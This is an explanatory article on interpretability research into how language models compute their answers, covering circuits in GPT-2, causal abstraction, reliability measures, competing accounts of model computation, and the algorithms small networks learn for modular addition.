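# How language models compute their answers, and what that implies about their reliability

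## What a language model computes and what counts as explaining it

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this step. The software picks one of the possible words or fragments, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The answers are often right, but researchers disagree about the computation that produces them. Some describe it as matching statistical patterns from the training text. Others see learned algorithms, large collections of partial rules of thumb, structures that resemble symbols, or an internal model of the situation under discussion. The disagreement matters in practice because different methods produce different errors. For example, a system that adds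 numbers by carrying digits will get different sums wrong than one that relies on resemblance to remembered sums.

### From a prompt to a probability

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually completes a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed the milk to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would. The model is small enough for researchers to study its internal parts. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

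The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The network holds one vector for each position in the text, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. An activation is the vector at one position and stage of this process.

Each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at every position up to that point, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds to the current position a weighted mix of further vectors ("values") that it has computed from the same positions. After the heads comes the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position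 without any input from the others. Neither part erases what was there before. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, one layer comes down to two additions, leaving aside some rescaling:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The last activation is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and MLP layers have added to it, so researchers can ask what any single component contributed. A final matrix converts the activation at the last position into a score s_i for every token i in the vocabulary, and the probability of token i is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j. If the model answers correctly, "Mary" has a higher probability than "John".

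In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which parts of GPT-2 small complete a sentence that mentions two names and repeats one of them. Their explanation covers 26 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises the proposed procedure in three steps: find the two names, detect the repeated one, and predict the other. "Name-mover" heads copy a name to the end of the sentence. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 steer them away from the repeated name, using a signal that mostly encodes the name's position, in effect "not the name in second position", rather than the name itself. A set of components that carries out one task, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their explanation, and the circuit does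 not always produce the right answer. In a rerun of the task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small was right on 79.7 per cent of prompts.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The name procedure developed during training, without anyone programming it. A network starts with random parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a large model then repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes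 incur large penalties.

A model trained only to predict text continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it by training it the same way on a smaller set of good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, human raters or an automatic check score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Many recent models have learned at this stage to write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that come before the final answer and become part of the network's input.

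At every stage, people decide what earns a reward but not how the network earns it. Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A correct sum gets the same reward whether the network carried the digits or used a shortcut that happens to work for numbers of that size.

### Problem, procedure and physical form

Cognitive scientists have long faced a similar difficulty with minds, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose using their methods. They start from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves and what an ideal solution would be; what procedure and representations it uses to reach or approximate that solution; and how the procedure is physically implemented.

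Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which suits shoppers because they expect the same total whatever order the items come in. The procedure could be column-by-column addition in decimal or a different method in binary, and the physical form could be gears or transistors. For the sentence about Mary and John, the problem is to predict the next token, the procedure is to find the repeated name and output the other one, and the physical form is a particular set of heads with particular parameters. People who disagree about whether a model "really" adds mostly disagree about its procedure. Ku and colleagues point out that with language models, people understand the problem best because they wrote the training objective, whereas the procedures come out of training and have to be discovered.

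Answers alone often cannot settle such a dispute. Suppose Anna and Ben each have to say whether a given year is a leap year. Anna checks whether the year is divisible by 4. Ben applies the full Gregorian rule, under which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. They agree on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, including 2000, but Anna wrongly calls 2100 a leap year. Her rule is a heuristic, a cue that often gives the right answer without applying the full rule. For someone who has only dealt with the years 1901 to 2099, those years are in distribution, meaning they are like the cases already seen, while 2100 is out of distribution.

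*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that, like Anna and Ben, perform about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The paper also warns that even success on unfamiliar data is no guarantee, because a model may succeed by accident. Anna, for example, gets the year 2400 right, though it lies far outside the tested range.

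### Testing a claim about a procedure

The easiest evidence to gather is behavioural. A tester chooses inputs on which the rival procedures give different answers and looks at the output. Asking about 2100 is more informative than asking about another fifty years from the twentieth century. But the tester must already have thought of the rival procedure. For language models, Barez and colleagues note that test questions leak into training text, which inflates scores, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Researchers therefore also look inside the model when its parameters are available.

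One common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations. If a probe can recover, say, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One of its three internal units holds x + y, another holds z, and the third holds x + y + z. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read x + y from the first unit without error, even though the network does not compute its answer by adding x and y first and then adding z.

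Probes can also mislead in other ways. A very flexible probe may learn to compute the property from unrelated signals, and a probe may fail because it is too crude to detect the property. Barez and colleagues describe a safeguard in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and count only how much better the real probe does.

To get evidence that a model uses an activation, researchers must change it during a run and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. They can blank out a component, or record its activation on one prompt and paste it into the run on another. An unchanged output does not prove that the model wasn't using the component. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have found independent groups of components that do exactly the same job, and have seen other components take over when they switched one off. They have also found that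 models can use different procedures on variations of the same task. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

Causal abstraction uses such interventions to test whether a simple algorithm describes a network. Researchers swap the value of a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding swap in the network, and check that both give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the addition of three numbers. The candidate algorithm computes a partial sum S = x + y and then adds z. On the input 1, 2, 3, it gives 6. On the input 4, 5, 6, the partial sum is 9. If that 9 replaces S while the algorithm works on 1, 2, 3, the result is 9 + 3 = 12. The corresponding swap is to run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace the activation thought to hold the partial sum with its value from the run on 4, 5, 6. If the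 network also gives 12, and matches the algorithm in the same way for every other pair of inputs, the activation plays the role of S. The tiny network that gave the misleading probe result fails this test because its output stays at 6 when its partial-sum unit is overwritten.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the two agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains this proportion as a degree of approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". The network that scored 88 per cent partly matched a logical algorithm for the task, while the one that scored 46 per cent showed no such structure.

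In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for calling an activation a representation of something: it must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be inaccurate. The last condition matters most for reliability. If the activation for x + y holds 9 when the true sum is 3, the final answer will be off by six, and an observer who knows the procedure can predict this error before seeing the output. Some researchers now use causal abstraction to forecast errors in this way.

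This method can mislead because networks usually spread a variable across many units, so researchers must search for a combination of units, a direction in the space of activations, that behaves like the variable. The more freedom the search has, the less a match means. With no restriction on how algorithm and network may correspond, any network matches any algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even tightly restricted searches can produce false explanations. Its example is a model that picks "is" or "are" by the number of the subject, with an added unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman and connects to nothing. A search can settle on the diagonal between that idle unit and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping activations along the diagonal transfers the "woman" signal and also changes the activation that controls the verb,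 so that "The man next to the counter" now continues with "are". The swapping test would then indicate that the model derives the verb from gender, although it never does. The researchers found the same effect in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and on two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A high swap score is therefore stronger evidence when the correspondence is simple and the explanation also holds on inputs not used in the search.

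### What reliability means

Most published scores for language models report average accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. Reliability is stricter, because it requires a model to be right consistently on repeated tries, on harmless variants of a question and on unfamiliar inputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks reliability into measurable parts, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, but most of the parts apply equally to models that only answer questions.

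Consistency is how similar a model's results are across repeated tries at the same task. Results can differ because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries on which it succeeds, and average over tasks. Two models can both be 80 per cent accurate on ten questions but differ in consistency. If model A always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong, it scores 1. If model B gets each question right on eight tries out of ten, it scores 0.36. A user can learn which questions model A gets wrong and avoid giving it those, but model B may get any of the questions wrong on a given try.

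Robustness here means accuracy after the inputs are changed divided by accuracy before, capped at 1. The change might be a paraphrase ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription") or a date in another format. Unfamiliar inputs such as the year 2100 are a harder test of robustness, because the correct answer may depend on a part of the rule that earlier cases never used.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A model that gives every answer with 80 per cent confidence and is right four times in five is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, separately. If Anna were certain of every answer,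 she would do well on all of these measures up to 2099, but she would be just as certain about 2100.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure safety, which they define as how often a system breaks set constraints and how much harm results. This matters mainly for systems that take actions. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had risen noticeably faster than reliability.

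## The competing accounts and the failures each one predicts

Researchers have proposed at least five accounts of how a language model computes its answers. The accounts come from different fields and partly answer different questions, but each predicts something about the model's errors.

### Five accounts of the computation

The best-known account is that language models match statistical patterns. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together according to how such words usually combine, without reference to what they mean. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the simplest form of this view, in which a language model is an enormous n-gram model. An n-gram model counts which words have followed each short sequence of words in its training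 text. After "The best pet is a", it gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat" if "dog" came next more often.

Other critics describe a looser kind of matching. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls it approximate retrieval, in which a model reconstructs something close to what it has seen in similar contexts instead of working out the answer. He has also argued for years that the chains of thought of newer models are less than they seem, according to *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, repeats a warning from 2012 that deep learning techniques have "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He cites a review by Caltech and Stanford researchers that catalogues reasoning failures, but a list of failures does not by itself show what procedure produced them.

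*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) lists behavioural evidence for the pattern-matching account. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, and minor formatting changes that preserve meaning can alter accuracy drastically. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that neural networks learned their training examples without learning rules that carried over to new combinations, but those networks predate today's language models. If models match patterns, they should make more errors on problems that are rarer in text, even when those problems are no harder. A fair test has to hold difficulty constant, because rare problems are often harder too. Nine-digit multiplications, for instance, are rarer and longer than two-digit ones.

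Researchers who study the insides of networks often conclude instead that training can produce an algorithm that runs on a circuit. A simple example is the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues identified in a two-layer model in 2021. Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and now reaches "Michael" again. When the model first processed "Jordan", an attention head in an early layer marked that position as coming after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer searches for a position with this mark, finds "Jordan" and makes it a likely next token. The same two steps work for "Marie Curie" and for random sequences of tokens, because they do not depend on the particular words.

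An algorithm like this should be equally accurate on common and rare content within its range, and its errors should come from particular steps. For example, if the text has mentioned both Michael Jordan and Michael Faraday, the search finds two matches, and these steps alone don't determine which surname to predict.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that models rely on heuristics, and François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, similarly writes that models reuse "program templates". Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". A model might have one rule for the last digit of a sum (two numbers ending in 5 give a sum ending in 0) and another for its rough size (two numbers near 50 give about 100). Together, these rules are enough to answer 45 + 55. Such a model should succeed unevenly, because it does well where several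 good rules overlap but may fail on a similar question that the rules don't cover, even if that question is a common one.

Paul Smolensky, R. Thomas McCoy and their colleagues want to explain how networks that compute with lists of numbers can handle language and logic, where the arrangement of the parts matters. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks pair each element, called a filler, with a role that gives its position, and then add up the pairs. In their simplest illustration, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for the letters A, B and C, and the roles are first and second place in a list. CA then becomes the vector [3, 1] and AC becomes [1, 3], so the vectors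 preserve the order.

A network with one general way of pairing fillers and roles would not need training on every combination. If it can represent the word "scientist" and the role of sentence subject, it should handle "scientist" as a subject even if the word never appeared in that role during training. McCoy and colleagues report evidence of such structure in seven language models.

A language model may also build an internal representation of the situation a text describes and answer from that. Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello had an "emergent world model". Suppose one text puts a coin under the left cup and then swaps the left and right cups, while another puts the coin under the right cup from the start. A system that tracks the situation should answer every later question about the coin in the same way for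 both texts. If it gets the situation wrong, its wrong answers to related questions should be consistent with each other.

### The predictions side by side

| Account | Who holds it | Predicted pattern of errors | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical pattern matching | Bender and colleagues, Kambhampati, Marcus | Errors rise as a problem becomes rarer in text, at equal difficulty | Equal accuracy on common and rare versions of a problem |
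| Learned algorithms in circuits | Elhage and colleagues, and other researchers who study network internals | Accuracy is steady within the algorithm's range, and errors come from particular steps | Scattered errors on similar inputs within that range |
| Large collections of heuristics | Mitchell, Chollet, Nikankin and colleagues | Success is patchy, with right and wrong answers to neighbouring questions | A single rule that explains all the answers, including those on unfamiliar inputs |
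| Symbolic structure in vectors | Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues | Success extends to new combinations of familiar parts | Failure when a familiar word appears in a new role |
| Internal model of the world | Li and colleagues | Answers agree when different descriptions lead to the same situation | Answers that depend on the route to the situation |

Two of these accounts can be true of the same answer. Symbolic structure concerns how a network organizes information, and an algorithm is a series of steps, so a circuit could carry out those steps on fillers and roles. Heuristics could also take their input from a model of the situation. The pattern-matching account conflicts most sharply with the rest, because many of its supporters think that the way models learn prevents them from doing anything more than matching patterns.

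### Does training on text leave only surface statistics?

The argument from training has a long history in linguistics. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics in the journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) set it out in four steps. First, language is a system of rules that generates sentences from structures. Second, language models are statistical models trained on strings of words. Third, linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's 1957 work that the surface statistics of strings cannot characterise such a system. Fourth, language models therefore do not model language.

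Chomsky's example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody had any reason to say it. A simple word-counting model cannot distinguish such a sentence from an equally rare ungrammatical one. Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that language models are "useless for linguistics". They argue that the models are probabilistic and work on external strings, whereas the human mind has an internal system that builds hierarchical structures recursively.

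Futrell and Mahowald call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman". They accept that models learn from strings and output probabilities, but they deny that the conclusion follows. People learn to speak from sound, and nobody infers that people can represent only sounds. One of their counterexamples is a grammar that is both probabilistic and recursive. In a toy version, a noun phrase is "the dog" with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 it is "the dog that chased" followed by another noun phrase. Because the second option contains a noun phrase, the grammar can generate phrases nested to any depth, and it assigns each one a probability, such as 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for "the dog that chased the dog".

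This shows only that a statistical learner could acquire a generative system. Whether a particular model has done so is an empirical question, as Futrell and Mahowald say, and they cite experiments on turning statements into questions. Two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the auxiliary of the main clause, turn "The boy can sing" into "Can the boy sing?" They differ on "The boy who is smiling can sing", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" The same training data can lead a model to either rule. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, had learned the first rule, which depends on word order. Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned the second, which depends on sentence structure.

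*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a network that McCoy and his colleagues steered towards a formal theory of syllables by training it on many languages that fit the theory. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000, and it handled words longer than any it had seen. But the theory's absolute rules became matters of degree in the network, which could still learn languages that are impossible under the theory, though it needed far more data. McCoy leaves open whether existing language models contain structures of this kind. If they do, they could follow a rule closely and still sometimes break it.

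### Which patterns, and how far they extend

"Pattern matching" is also a vague charge. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the phrase describes what training rewards but not the system that training produces. He compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain the river's course. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, essentially everything a model does is pattern matching. Anna's rule of dividing by 4 is a pattern in the calendar, and so is Ben's full Gregorian rule, so a model that matches patterns could give either answer about 2100. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies which patterns the model uses and how far they extend beyond the training examples.

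Zimmerman and colleagues tested the claim that models use only surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur near each other. They described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules whose correct outputs would be unlikely in normal text. They then collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Surface statistics alone cannot easily explain this. But performance varied greatly between models, and familiar wording still strongly influenced the outputs.

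*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as swapping one fragment of an input for another that has behaved the same way in training. Suppose "the capital of France" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower" have led to the same answers in several training questions. A learner that knows who the mayor of the capital of France is can then name the mayor of the city with the Eiffel Tower. The definition sets an exact boundary, called the "coverage" of a training set, which contains the training examples and every input that a learner can reach from them through such swaps. A learner that relies on swaps alone has no basis for a reliable answer outside the coverage.

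To test this, Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on artificial tasks. In the simplest task, the first two of three symbols determined a hidden value, and that value and the third symbol determined the answer. They chose these relationships at random so that the networks could rely on little besides swaps. With 50 possible symbols, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about 1 in 50, no better than guessing, however long the networks trained.

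Inside the coverage, success depended on how many shared contexts had shown two fragments to be interchangeable. One context is enough in principle, but the networks improved slowly on inputs with so little support, even after extensive training. This provides a mechanism for the prediction about rare problems, because a rare combination can belong to the training distribution and still have too little support. Writing out intermediate steps reduced how much data the networks needed, but it did not fully solve a harder kind of task, in which one symbol affects the answer through two separate paths.

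The definition also implies that a learner that gets beyond the coverage is doing something other than pattern matching. It might do this by using a general property, such as the fact that a + b equals b + a. For now, Chang and colleagues can compute coverage only for inputs of fixed length, so they cannot locate the boundary for a model trained on a large part of the web.

### Understanding, evidence and mixed mechanisms

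Beckmann and Queloz believe that research on the internals of models has made the purely statistical picture untenable. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means linking concepts into facts and being able to update them as a situation changes, as in a game of Othello. Principled understanding means replacing many separate facts with a rule that generates them, such as a method of addition in place of a table of sums. The second and third tiers correspond roughly to the world-model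 and algorithm accounts.

Kelly accepts that models have this rich internal structure but denies that it makes their answers count as knowledge. People normally trust a claim because it is connected to evidence, reasoning or testimony. In his view, training preserves the regularities of text but loses the connection between a particular statement and the evidence for it. A model can therefore write a perfectly formatted reference to a work that does not exist. The objection is weaker for arithmetic, where the question contains all the information needed and a correct algorithm is a good reason to trust the result. It is much stronger for a date or a quotation, since even a well-organised internal representation of a fact may be false.

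Different accounts can also be true of different tasks in the same model. Training favours any mechanism that improves predictions, and a large network has room for many. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which have widely different specialties and work mostly in isolation. They cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who separated parameters that matter for many kinds of input from those that matter only in specific cases. Removing the specialised parameters suppressed verbatim recitation and the answering of factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning. Retrieval may therefore be a good description of how a model recites a poem but not of how it draws an inference.

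Mechanisms can compete over a single answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe work on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that processes logical form correctly, alongside other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible. The second kind can override the first, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid one that all apples are fruits. A test that used only arguments with plausible content could not distinguish these mechanisms.

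## Clock arithmetic: small networks whose algorithm has been worked out

The clearest support for the view that language models run learned algorithms comes from networks far smaller than any chatbot. Researchers train a small network on one fully defined task, then work out its algorithm from its parameters. The best-known task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In general, a + b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P.

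### From memorised sums to a general method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them, making 40,000 passes through that set. It soon answered all of the training questions correctly but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen questions climbed quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

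Nanda and colleagues found that the jump came from gradual changes inside the network. It memorised its training questions in the first 1,400 rounds. Over the next 8,000, it developed a general method, though its results on unseen questions stayed poor. The memorised answers then faded until about round 14,000, leaving the general method in control. This shift was probably caused by weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking all the parameters. The general method works with smaller parameters than memorised sums need, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never made the jump.

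### How the network adds

The method places the numbers from 0 to P − 1 evenly around a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle wa, with w = 2π/P. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network stores each number as the coordinates of its point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

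cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Both identities require the network to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention heads can do this because they multiply values by attention weights, and here both vary with the input numbers. The MLP layer completes the calculation. The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

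cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or any number of full turns, and here that happens only if c is the correct answer.

For example, 4 + 5 modulo 7 is 2. Neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart on the circle, so 4 is at 205.7 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. In coordinates, 4 is (−0.90, −0.43) and 5 is (−0.22, −0.97), and applying the two identities gives (−0.22, 0.97), the coordinates of 2. The table gives the score of each candidate, first on this circle and then on a second circle where every number is at twice the angle.

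| Candidate c | Score at w | Score at 2w | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

On the first circle alone, the correct answer beats its neighbours by 0.38. With both circles, the lead grows to 1.60.

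With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, and the nearest wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. Changing the frequency, which means using w = 2πk/113 for another whole number k, only rearranges the numbers around the circle, so some wrong answer always sits next to the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. One that is wrong by 16 scores 0.99 and 0.96 at those two frequencies but −0.65 at k = 52.

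### Removing frequencies

Regular waves in the activations could be as misleading as a successful probe, so Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five made the predictions clearly worse, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. When they kept only the five, the network's average penalty fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making its predictions slightly worse. Removing the sine and cosine directions of all five frequencies from the MLP layer's output made the network do worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

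Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later confirmed that the explanation meets a set of formal conditions, but also reported signs that the explanation does not fully capture the network's behaviour.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn a different method for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the method described above, called the clock, while those with fixed attention weights tended to learn another, called the pizza. The weights had to depend more on the input for wider networks to learn the clock.

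With fixed attention weights, a network has no easy way to multiply, and the pizza method avoids the need. It averages the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. Finding the line takes only absolute values, which an MLP layer computes easily. The score for c becomes:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

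The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, this distance is close to zero, so all the candidates' scores shrink together. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums.

The formula thus predicts which questions a pizza network is more likely to get wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by cutting networks down to a single circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at certain values of a − b, whereas the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the pizza network got 91.4 per cent right and the clock network 100 per cent. Both intact networks answered every question correctly, so their answers alone could not have shown that they worked differently.

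The intact pizza network compensates for inputs where the pizza factor is zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that most of its neurons respond mainly to one frequency and weakly to double that frequency. The weak response adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)), which is largest for exactly those inputs. As a result, the clock formula accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in this network's final scores and the pizza formula for only 86 per cent.

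The clock and the pizza can count as two algorithms or one, depending on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the sets share. Many networks are harder to classify, though. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

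Some of the apparent disorder may come from the researchers' tools. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found waves at all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a small transformer multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves the remainder 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found a small set of frequencies, as in addition.

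### The same adder inside a larger task

Studying a network that only adds reveals little about how an addition circuit would work as part of something bigger. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19", where the answer modulo 59 is 36. They withheld about 30 per cent of the number pairs from training in every form, so if the network never saw 1 + 3, it never saw c + 3 with c = 1 either. They also kept some variables out of certain positions. For example, a and b never came first in a sum.

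The trained network got 99.4 per cent of the withheld sums right and 99.6 per cent of the problems with variables in new positions. It looks up the value of each variable with a variant of the induction head, then passes the two numbers to the same MLP layer that adds plain numbers. When run separately on all pairs of numbers, the adding part was right 99.94 per cent of the time, and its neurons showed the familiar waves.

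Both the algorithm account and the symbolic account predict this kind of success, because the adder works the same way wherever its numbers come from. But the network generalised only if its training data included about a quarter of all number pairs, and at least one problem with two variables for every five plain sums. The analysis of its internals is also based on a single training run. Large language models also contain periodic representations of numbers, but that alone does not show that they add in this way.

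### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

We can measure the clock network's reliability without understanding how it works, by having a computer try all 12,769 possible questions. Most tasks have far too many possible inputs for this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network could replace most of this checking and still guarantee a minimum accuracy.

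Gross and colleagues trained networks to pick the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs when K = 4 and more than a billion billion when K = 10. The 151 networks trained for K = 4 each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the whole number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and it copies what it attends to into the output.

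A proof, in this setting, is a calculation on the network's parameters that gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The longest proof consists of running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. A compact proof uses the explanation to skip cases, but must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that these networks must get the list 9, 20, 31, 12 right if they are right on certain simpler lists. The simpler lists keep 31 as the largest number and 12 as the last, and contain at most one other number from the original.

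The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Checking every input took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network. Checking only the simpler lists took about 34 million and guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy on average. Strategies that used the full explanation took about 2 million, but the best of them guaranteed 70.2 per cent. In general, shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

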